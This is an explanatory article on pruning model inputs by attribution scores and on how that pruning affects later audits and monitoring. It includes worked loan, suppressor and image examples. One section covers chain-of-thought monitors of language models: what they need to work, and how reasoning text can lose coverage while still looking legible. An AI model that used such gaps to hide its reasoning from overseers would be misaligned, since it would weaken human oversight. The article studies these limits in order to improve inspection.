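# Pruning inputs by attribution scores and its effects on later monitorability

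## Attribution scores, pruning and what a later audit needs

An attribution score estimates how much one input, or one part of a network, contributes to a machine-learning model's output. Banks, hospitals and AI developers use these scores to explain predictions. They also use them to make models smaller by dropping the inputs with the lowest scores, which is called input pruning. A pruned model costs less to run and is often about as accurate as the original. Pruning may also raise or lower a model's monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a property of the model's behaviour from what the model exposes. Most of the evidence for this effect is indirect and comes from work on feature selection, network compression, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and language models.

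Attribution is narrower than interpretability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, while attribution only splits a single prediction into one contribution per input. Any model can have attribution scores, including one that nobody understands.

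### Five ways to score one loan model

In this example, a model estimates the risk that a borrower will default. It multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of default. Higher log-odds mean a higher risk. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income ($ thousands) | −0.01 | 70 | 50 | +0.20 |
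| Loan amount ($ thousands) | +0.03 | 15 | 20 | +0.15 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | +0.01 | 18 | 28 | +0.10 |
| Credit score | −0.02 | 700 | 680 | +0.40 |
| Employment length missing (1 = yes) | +0.50 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.45 |

Each score is the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average on that input. The five scores add up to 1.30, which is how far this applicant's output is above the average output. Attribution methods largely agree on a model this simple. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula for Shapley scores when the inputs are independent, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives it for integrated gradients. The methods give different scores once a model has curves, thresholds or inputs that interact.

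A gradient score is the slope of the output with respect to one input, measured at the applicant's actual values. For income, it is the rate at which the log-odds would change if income rose very slightly. This method needs the least compute, because a single backward pass through a neural network gives the slopes for all inputs. Some versions multiply the slope by the input's value. Gradient scores can miss an important input where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it accounts for the whole rise. A loan model in which income stops mattering above some level would have the same problem with high earners.

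Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In the flat-ground example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both baselines are 0, each input gets a score of ½. If one baseline is 1 and the other is 0, the input with the baseline of 0 gets the full score of 1.

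Shapley scores, which most practitioners compute with Lundberg and Lee's SHAP software, come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The analyst starts from the average prediction, reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the prediction. The shift can depend on which inputs are already known, so the analyst averages over every order of revealing them. Five inputs can be revealed in 120 orders, but there are only 32 combinations of known and unknown inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six blocks, which takes 64 model evaluations for each reference applicant, and treats the block with the largest score as the leading candidate reason for a refusal. Shapley scores and integrated gradients can disagree even on simple functions. If the output is the smaller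 of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley scores split it evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Ablation means removing an input and recording what changes. A model with five inputs still expects five numbers, so each method has to define removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, that rely on some form of it. Some substitute a neutral value, some average over many plausible values, and some train a separate model without the input. The result can describe one applicant or the whole dataset. Removing inputs one at a time misses redundancy between them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021)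 gives the example of a model that answers yes if either of two signals is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, so that signal looks useless.

Attention scores exist only in models with an attention mechanism, the part of a language model that weighs other words in the text as it processes each one. The five-input loan model has no such mechanism, but a model that read the applicant's letter might. Analysts use the attention weights as scores, though researchers dispute whether they should. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were frequently unrelated to gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) cites evidence that the words with the highest weights do generally influence the output more than those with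 the lowest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a small model trained to predict ablation effects from attention weights. This model performs about as well as a method that runs new ablations for every example and needs far more compute, but it ignores interactions between words.

### What the scores decide

Developers can use attribution scores to choose a model's inputs. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained a model on 87 inputs from the Lending Club loan platform, ranked the inputs with SHAP, and trained a simpler model on the highest-ranked ones. Using more than ten inputs did not substantially improve accuracy.

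Shapley scores and integrated gradients both have versions that score a network's neurons instead of its inputs. A developer can then delete the weights, neurons or attention heads that score lowest, which is called component pruning. This leaves the list of inputs unchanged, though it may change which of them the network uses.

Attribution scores can also shape training. In distillation, the small model (the student) can learn to copy the larger model's attributions as well as its answers. A training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, can include a penalty for high scores on inputs the developer distrusts. These methods keep all the inputs but shift the model's reliance from some to others.

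A system can prune inputs once for all cases or separately for each case. In the loan example, the flag for missing employment length has the highest score for this applicant. For the nine in ten applicants whose employment length is on file, its score is −0.05, and its average absolute score across all applicants is 0.09. A bank that prunes once for everyone might well drop the flag. A bank that keeps the two highest-scoring inputs for each applicant would keep the flag here and drop it for almost all others. Pruning case by case also creates a mask, which is a record of the inputs kept for each applicant. An auditor who has the pruned data but not the mask cannot tell which inputs the model received.

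Retraining after an input is dropped also changes the weights on the remaining inputs. Suppose the bank drops income. Without retraining, it enters the average of 70 for everybody, this applicant's output falls by 0.20, and the other four weights stay the same. With retraining, the weight on debt payments as a share of income may grow, because that input carries some information about income, and the old scores no longer describe the model in use. Zhou and colleagues note that a retrained model can reach the same accuracy through a different input, so matching accuracy does not show that the original model made no use of the dropped one. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) reports a related result for component pruning in image models, where recovered accuracy did not guarantee that the pruned network behaved like the original. The experiments did not include a retrained full-size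 network for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of pruning from the effect of retraining.

### Four kinds of later inspection

An audit is a one-off examination of a model for faults, bias or unwanted behaviour. A monitor is a person or program that checks a model continuously while it is in use. Together, audits and monitors rely on four kinds of inspection, each of which needs different material.

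The simplest audit compares outcomes across groups, for instance a bank's loan refusal rates for men and women. The auditor needs the decisions and each applicant's group, plus repayment records if the question is about errors, but does not need to see inside the model or understand its inputs. Pruning an input from the model need not delete it from the bank's files, but if the bank then stops collecting it, the auditor loses that information too.

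A person can instead read the attributions and look for something that should not be there. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. If the cancer centre stamps the time on its images, the model may learn to rely on the stamp, and a doctor who sees a high score in that corner can object. For this to work, the scores must pick out the true cause and the reader must recognise it. Zhou and colleagues tested the first requirement on photographs of birds. They shuffled the labels and added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to one class only, so that a model could predict the labels well only by using the artefact. None of the five scoring methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image, compared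 with the 40% expected from random scores. The reader also needs a complete list of the attributions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of credit decisions from four inputs per case. These held 72.3% of the attribution on average, and the language model did not receive the other inputs.

An automatic alarm can check attribution scores without a person reading them. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes one that compares the ranking of inputs in live data with their ranking in the training data. It requires the stored ranking, the live inputs and access to the model, but not the true outcomes, which may take years to arrive for a loan. It also works on inputs without a clear meaning, since an unnamed column can move in the ranking like any other. However, *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts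 on Performance* (2024) finds it unclear when such alarms reliably signal a loss of accuracy.

Many language models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer, which allows a fourth inspection. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor as an automated system that reads this text and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. They argue that this can work because models need written steps for some hard tasks and tend to write their reasoning down on easier ones too. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list what the method needs: the text must exist, the model must depend on it for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must match the computation the model performed, the monitor must catch the harm, and the text must add something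 to what the model's actions already reveal. Outside checks require access to the raw text. These conditions can weaken from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for its model GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models.

### Two claims, and the case for fewer inputs

The worry about pruning by attribution combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that pruning makes a model rely on fewer inputs, and on ones that people find hard to read. A test would measure how much of the output depends on unreadable inputs before and after pruning, and would include a comparison model retrained without pruning. The second is that later inspection detects fewer problems. A test would plant a known fault in both the pruned model and the comparison model, then count how often the same inspection catches it at the same rate of false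 alarms. The same inspector must examine both models, because monitorability depends on the inspector, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

Concentration can occur with no loss of detection. Suppose pruning leaves the loan model relying mainly on the flag for missing employment length. A blank might mean unemployment, self-employment or a skipped box, so the flag tells a loan officer little. Comparing refusal rates would still reveal a gap between groups, because the comparison doesn't use the model's inputs.

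Detection can also fall even when the remaining text is readable. Emmons and colleagues took chains of thought from correct answers to hard questions and deleted paragraphs, or the most important step. An automatic grader then gave much lower marks for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer, but often still gave high marks for legibility. The researchers were editing finished text to test the grader, so the result shows that text can lose coverage and stay legible, but not how often pruning by attribution has this effect.

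Many practitioners reasonably expect the opposite of both claims. Schwartz and colleagues prune to make credit models easier to supervise, and they cite the European Banking Authority's advice against an excessive number of explanatory inputs. Their full model contained an interaction that made high earners with small loans look riskier than low earners with large ones, which makes no financial sense. A model with 87 inputs has 3,741 pairs that could interact this way, while a model with ten has 45. Most of the ten inputs they kept are easy to understand, such as credit score, loan amount and income, although the list also includes "employment length missing" and "lives in New York". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly predicts that parts of a network with fewer connections will be easier to trace, but acknowledges that size is only a proxy for interpretability.

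Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the expectation in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight, and that either displayed its weights or hid them. The two-input and eight-input models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Fewer inputs made the model easier to understand, since people who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. These people were no better at following the model when it was right. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference essentially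 disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the odd case. The experiments show that people who can predict a model may still miss its errors, though the harm here came from displaying the weights rather than from the number of inputs. Because the experiments held the predictions fixed, they cannot show what retraining on fewer inputs does to a model.

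## How a score decides which inputs stay

Pruning by attribution usually runs as a loop. A developer trains a model on all the inputs, scores each input on many cases, and ranks the inputs by their average scores. The developer then removes the lowest-ranked inputs, retrains the model on the rest, and checks its accuracy. If accuracy holds up, the developer may remove more.

### From single scores to a ranking

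An input's score can be positive for one case and negative for another, so the scores can cancel out when averaged. For example, the scores of the loan model's flag for missing employment length average to exactly zero across all applicants. Developers therefore average the absolute scores, which gives 0.09 for this flag.

The method of averaging can change the ranking. Most developers average the raw absolute scores. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) first divides each case's scores by their total, so that every case counts equally. Suppose income and debt score 2.0 and 1.6 for one applicant, and 0.02 and 0.18 for another. Income ranks first on the raw averages (1.01 to 0.89), but debt ranks first on the averaged shares (67% to 33%).

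The developer also has to choose a cutoff, commonly a fixed number of inputs, a minimum score, or the point at which accuracy starts to fall. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) observe in *MinShap* that selecting inputs by average SHAP score and a chosen threshold generally lacks formal statistical guarantees.

Even an average score of zero does not prove that a model ignores an input. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample with two inputs whose values always fall on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on both inputs, yet one of them has a SHAP score of zero at every point. This can happen because SHAP mixes values from different cases, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, which never occur in the data. The researchers chose the model's outputs at those points so that this input's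 scores on the ring came to zero.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately and compute each input's average score on the shuffled rows. They prove that an input with a small average has little effect on the model's output, so a developer can safely discard it. The test is cautious because an input that matters only for impossible combinations of values also scores above zero. The proof applies to the model before any retraining.

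The accuracy check at the end of the loop measures how well the remaining inputs predict the target, on average, in data like the training data. It does not measure which of those inputs the retrained model relies on, or whether a person can understand them. A shortcut such as the time stamp on X-rays can remain after every round, because it also predicts the diagnosis in test images from the same hospitals. Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when accuracy drops sharply for a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for 1% of applicants and doesn't change for the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

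### Positive scores for redundant inputs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science. It rests on the Shapley formula, which gives input *j* this score:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every S that does not contain *j*. V(S) measures what the inputs in S achieve without the others, so the last bracket is the gain from adding *j* to them. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *j*. With three inputs, the gain from adding *j* has a weight of 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one other input, and 1/3 when S contains both.

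Analysts explaining a single prediction usually define V(S) as the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. To rank inputs over a whole dataset, they can define V(S) as how much of the target's variance the best predictor that uses only the inputs in S can explain.

Zheng and Raskutti use explained variance to show that a redundant input can have a positive score. In their example, X1 causes X2, X2 causes X3, and X3 causes the target Y. X1 has a variance of 1, and each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1:

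X2 = X1 + noise, X3 = X2 + noise, Y = X3 + noise

X1 alone explains 1 unit of Y's variance, X2 alone 2 units, and X3 alone 3 units. X1 and X2 affect Y only through X3, so they add nothing once the predictor has X3. The table shows how much each input adds for every order in which the predictor can receive the inputs.

| Order | Gain from X1 | Gain from X2 | Gain from X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
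| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

X1 receives 11% of the total and X2 receives 28%. A developer who cut every input with less than 10% would keep all three, although a model with X3 alone would predict just as well.

A different choice of V can remove the problem. If a trained model outputs X3 and ignores the other two inputs, the usual SHAP calculation gives X1 and X2 a score of zero. But trained networks often don't ignore irrelevant inputs completely. Katakam trained networks on synthetic data with 20 inputs, most of them noise. SHAP placed 16% of its attribution on the noise inputs in a linear task, and 41% and 50% in two nonlinear ones. The networks in the nonlinear tasks fitted their training data perfectly, so they may have used some of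 the noise. If they did, the scores accurately described the networks, though not the process that generated the data.

Zheng and Raskutti propose MinShap, which takes the smallest gain in each column instead of the average. The minimum is 0 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3, so MinShap selects X3 alone. In their simulations with 20 inputs, MinShap identified the relevant inputs more accurately than three standard selection methods. It also selected similar sets from one simulated dataset to the next, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.67 to 0.74 for a method that leaves out one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. But MinShap assumes that an input which adds nothing to one set of inputs also adds nothing to any larger set. Some useful inputs break this assumption, as the noise-cancelling example below shows.

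### Correlated inputs share credit

Correlation can also lower the scores of useful inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider *d* identical inputs that carry a single signal. Each input gets 1/*d* of the signal's Shapley value. Leaving out one input at a time gives each a score of zero, because the others still carry the signal.

Suppose ten copies of a signal together explain 1 unit of variance, and a separate input explains 0.2. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1. A cut-off at 0.15 would remove all ten copies and keep only the weaker input, losing five-sixths of the explained variance. The accuracy check would reveal a mistake this large, but it might not reveal the loss of a group that carries a weaker signal.

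A more careful developer removes one input at a time and recomputes the scores. Removing a copy raises the scores of the remaining copies. At the same cut-off of 0.15, the process stops with six copies left, each scoring 0.167. The data don't determine which six remain. MinShap does not help, because each copy adds nothing when another copy is present, so all ten have a minimum of zero.

A trained model may also rely on the copies unequally. If two inputs are identical, a linear model can give them weights of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or any other pair with the same sum, without changing its predictions on any real case. SHAP scores depend on the weights, so an accident of training may put one copy at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. Keeping one rather than the other makes no difference to prediction, but it can matter to an auditor, for instance if one input is an applicant's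 income and the other is an unlabelled code that a data broker derived from it.

Some statisticians favour Shapley values partly because they split credit equally among copies of an input, whereas leaving out one input at a time would give every copy a score of zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that sharing the credit solves the problem, because a user may still conclude that none of the copies matters. They prefer an adjusted form of leaving out one input at a time, partly because an increase in prediction error has a clear meaning, unlike a Shapley value of 7.2. They acknowledge that no measure is perfect and that correcting for correlation introduces other biases.

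### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can have a high score and no relation to the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs. The target is a signal that equals +1 or −1. X1 is the signal plus noise, and X2 is the noise alone. The best predictor is X1 − X2, which removes the noise and leaves only the signal. An input like X2, which helps prediction only by cancelling noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

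If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a model with X1 alone is right 84% of the time. A model with X2 alone is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A model with both is always right.

When the signal is +1 and the noise is 0.8, X1 is 1.8, X2 is 0.8 and the model's output is 1. If both inputs average zero, the SHAP scores are +1.8 for X1 and −0.8 for X2. Over many cases, the average absolute scores are about 1.17 and 0.80, so X2 holds 41% of the total and would survive most cut-offs. Wilming and colleagues show that integrated gradients, plain gradients and several other popular methods also give X2 a non-zero score. A higher cut-off would not reliably remove X2 and keep X1, because they can construct cases in which X2 has more than twice the weight of X1.

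Keeping X2 is correct for prediction, since accuracy falls from 100% to 84% without it. But an auditor who sees X2 near the top of the list and checks it against the target will find no correlation. The auditor may then wrongly conclude that the model has learned something spurious, or that X2 must carry information about the target after all. The auditor can see X2's role only by looking at X1 and X2 together. When X1 is 1.8, for example, X2 is 0.8 if the target is +1 and 2.8 if it is −1.

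*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how an input unrelated to a disease could get a high score. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who sees a high score for age could easily assume that older patients have a higher risk of the disease.

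The same problem affects audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove that attribute's influence from another input. In the two-input example, the output X1 − X2 is uncorrelated with X2. If a developer removes X2, the model has to rely on X1, which contains the noise, and its output then has a correlation of 0.71 with X2. Removing a sensitive input can therefore make a model's decisions correlate more strongly with it.

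Some scoring methods give a suppressor a score of zero. One version of the Shapley value measures a set of inputs by multiplying each input's weight by its correlation with the target and summing the results. X2 has no correlation with the target, so it adds nothing to the sum and scores zero. This score is useful for finding which inputs are related to the target, but a developer who pruned by it would lose the 16 points of accuracy that X2 provides. MinShap would also drop X2 because X2 adds nothing on its own, even though it adds a great deal once X1 is present. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the target does not cause any of the inputs. That assumption fails here because the signal is part of X1.

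### The dispute over whether these scores are errors

Researchers disagree about whether a high score for an input like X2 is a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two senses in which an input can be important: it can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to the target. X2 is important only in the first sense. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same kind of example and, as its title suggests, treats the high score as a false positive.

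Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property, under which an input may have a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the target. They argue that attribution methods need this property if people are to use them to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the real world. Common tests of attribution do not enforce it. Many remove a high-scoring input and check whether accuracy falls, which also happens when the input is a suppressor. But Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may only want to know which inputs a model uses, so as to prune the rest. X2's score is useful and correct for that purpose.

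Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise another objection that does not depend on correlated data. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. One of their examples has three yes/no inputs, A, B and C. The output equals B if A is yes and C if A is no. When A is yes, B is no and C is yes, the output is no, and changing C cannot alter it, so C is irrelevant. Yet if all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for A, −3/8 for B and +1/8 for C. C gets a nonzero score because it would affect the output if A were no. Huang and Marques-Silva also report classifiers in which an irrelevant input has a higher score than a relevant one.

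Zheng and Raskutti argue, roughly, that attribution and selection need not agree because they are fundamentally different scientific questions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this view on the grounds that people who use Shapley values expect an input with no influence on a prediction to get zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise concludes that non-zero scores for irrelevant inputs undermine the use of Shapley values for selecting inputs.

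How strong the objection is depends on how a developer prunes. The classifier needs C whenever A is no, so dropping C for everyone would be a mistake. But this one prediction stays the same without C, so a system that prunes case by case would be wrong to treat C's score of 1/8 as a sign that the prediction needs it. Suppressors pose a practical difficulty because developers and auditors often read the same list of scores. A developer can keep X2 because accuracy falls without it, but an auditor also needs to know that X2 corrects X1.

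### Pruning a network-intrusion detector

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) show the loop in use more fully in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They compared scoring methods for network-intrusion detectors on four public datasets. These detectors classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack, using inputs such as packet lengths and connection times.

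The researchers were mainly concerned that scoring methods test a model on traffic that could not exist, much as SHAP runs a model on points off the ring. For example, a method may set flags that belong only to TCP, a common internet protocol, on a connection that does not use TCP. The researchers built "protocol-aware" versions of SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs around one case, and DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Some of the new versions repair impossible inputs before the model processes them, while others use a more realistic reference.

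In the pruning experiment, the researchers ranked the inputs by their average absolute score over 5,000 cases. They then removed inputs, first in large steps and then in smaller ones, and tested each reduced set on a stand-in model, a random forest of 50 decision trees. They stopped when the forest's macro-F1 fell by more than 0.01. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches, and macro-F1 gives every type of traffic equal weight. Finally, they retrained four kinds of classifier on the remaining inputs and tested them on separate data.

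The table shows ten of the 16 results. The change in F1 is the median over the available combinations of classifier and dataset.

| Basis for pruning | Inputs removed | Change in weighted F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol-aware integrated gradients, neural network | 90.5% | −0.89 |
| Protocol-aware DeepLIFT, neural network | 89.6% | −0.94 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP, neural network | 85.3% | −0.68 |
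| Standard integrated gradients, neural network | 88.5% | −2.25 |
| Standard SHAP, neural network | 86.5% | −1.88 |
| Protocol-aware LIME, neural network | 84.3% | −4.27 |
| Standard LIME, neural network | 59.1% | −1.15 |
| Chi-squared test | 80.6% | −0.87 |
| Information gain | 80.6% | −0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | 80.6% | −0.70 |

Using three of the twelve attribution rankings, the researchers could remove about 85 to 90% of the inputs with a loss of less than one point. Some runs with protocol-aware integrated gradients kept only six to eight inputs. The other nine rankings all led to losses of more than a point. Simple statistical tests, which need no attribution scores, removed 80.6% of the inputs with a loss similar to that of the best three rankings, so much of the data was redundant under any reasonable ranking.

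The measure of success, weighted F1, was also less strict than the stopping rule because it counts each type of traffic in proportion to how common it is. If an attack makes up 1% of the traffic and its F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, weighted F1 falls by 0.8 percentage points. The stopping rule gives rare attacks equal weight, but the researchers applied it only to the stand-in forest. A retrained detector could therefore miss most attacks of a rare type while its weighted F1 fell by less than a percentage point. The published averages do not show whether this happened.

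### Different rankings, similar accuracy

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings agreed. They compared 66 pairs of configurations on each dataset, where a configuration is a scoring method applied to a particular kind of model. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.26 and 0.31 on every dataset. The overlap between the five highest-ranked inputs averaged only 0.17 to 0.32, where 1 means the same five inputs.

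Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different models, which may actually use different inputs. But scoring methods also give different results for the same model. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 for the same neural network. Standard LIME relies on random samples, and repeated runs on that dataset and network had an average overlap of only 0.17 in their top inputs.

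Low average agreement between rankings suggests, but does not prove, that quite different sets of inputs can pass the same accuracy test. The average includes configurations that lost several points of F1. Two of the three best rankings, from protocol-aware integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, had correlations above 0.9 with each other on three of the datasets, so they probably kept similar inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not publish the lists of surviving inputs, which would show how much the sets differ.

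Katakam's results on real data also leave open whether different scoring methods choose the same inputs. He ranked the inputs of two datasets, one on income and one on credit-card default, with five scoring methods, then removed the highest-ranked inputs in stages and retrained the model each time. Accuracy fell at almost the same rate for all five methods, with a difference of about 1.7% between the best and the worst on the income data. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important inputs, but accuracy would fall in the same way if they had chosen different inputs that carry the same information.

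When inputs are correlated, many different subsets are likely to be equally accurate. Suppose a dataset has 20 inputs in five groups of four, and the inputs within each group are copies of one another. A model needs one input from each group, so 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 different sets of five inputs give exactly the same accuracy. Real inputs are rarely perfect copies, but many sets of close substitutes would still pass a test that allows accuracy to fall by one point.

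When several sets of inputs pass the accuracy test, the scoring method, the way the developer averages the scores, or chance differences in training determine which set is kept. A developer who compared several of these sets could pick the one that people find easiest to understand, with little loss of accuracy. The standard pruning loop omits this comparison and keeps whichever set it reaches.

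## Whether people can read the inputs that survive

Carter, Jain and colleagues ran the closest test of whether people can understand the inputs that survive pruning, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). They removed 95% of the pixels from every photograph in a standard collection, trained new networks on the remaining 5%, and asked people to classify some of the reduced images. The networks were about as accurate as before, while people classified only about one in five images correctly. Carter and colleagues call this fault overinterpretation, which means that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where a person can see nothing relevant.

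### Classifying photographs from 51 pixels

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, ship and bird. Each image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. To choose which pixels to keep, the researchers used backward selection, a form of ablation that recomputes the scores after every removal:

1. Run a trained network on the full image and record the class it predicts.
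2. Mask one pixel by setting it to the average value, record the network's confidence in the predicted class, and restore the pixel. Do the same for every other pixel.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowered the confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining pixels until none are left.

The researchers kept the 51 pixels that would be removed last, about 5% of the image. The full procedure takes about 525,000 runs of the network per image. This is case-by-case pruning, because each image keeps a different set of pixels.

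Carter and colleagues did this for all the training and test images. They then trained new networks from scratch on the selected pixels of the training images and tested them on those of the test images. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random 5% of each image's pixels. The table shows accuracy for three network designs.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
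| Full images | Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks could classify images from the selected pixels without retraining. Their confidence was slightly higher than on full images, by an average of 0.035 for ResNet20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same networks did no better than chance on randomly chosen pixels.

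Four people tried to classify 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. They scored 19% with 5% of the pixels (51 pixels), 40% with 30% and 68% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and earlier work puts human accuracy on the full images at about 94%. The comparison with the networks is a little unfair, because the people saw no training examples and the retrained networks learned from thousands of masked images. The result shows that people can't reliably read the surviving pixels. It doesn't show that backward selection picks less readable pixels than chance would, because any 51 scattered pixels are hard to read and the researchers didn't test people on randomly chosen ones.

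On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the original procedure would take about 4 billion runs per image. Carter and colleagues instead used gradients to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time. An Inception v3 network retrained on the selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a network trained on full images. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can do without most of them, and retraining on a random 10% still gave 64.5%, so careful selection added only 7 points. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had reported a similar result for another network, which scored 63.5% on a random 10% of pixels and 76.7% on full images.

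Some of the pixels that survived in ImageNet images were in places that made sense. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a pizza they followed the plate and the table. An auditor could recognise bamboo as a shortcut and object to it. For a traffic light, the selected pixels were in the sky, which is harder to explain.

Both experiments show that a few pixels are enough for a network to make its prediction. They do not show that the network ignores the other 973 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image when given the full image. They also do not show that pruning increased the reliance on unreadable pixels, since the original networks made nearly the same predictions from the same few pixels.

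The pixels that suffice for one network usually don't suffice for another. A ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on its own selected pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. On the same pixels, ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that a network could learn to use.

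Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. The first averages the outputs of several networks, so the answer depends on several patterns at once. The second, input dropout, deletes a random 20% of pixels in both training and testing. Dropout lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary images but raised it by 6 points on images with blur, noise and other damage. Both remedies increased the number of pixels a network needed for a confident answer. The researchers count this as an improvement because people do better with more pixels, but they did not test people on the larger sets.

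### Cutting a question to one word

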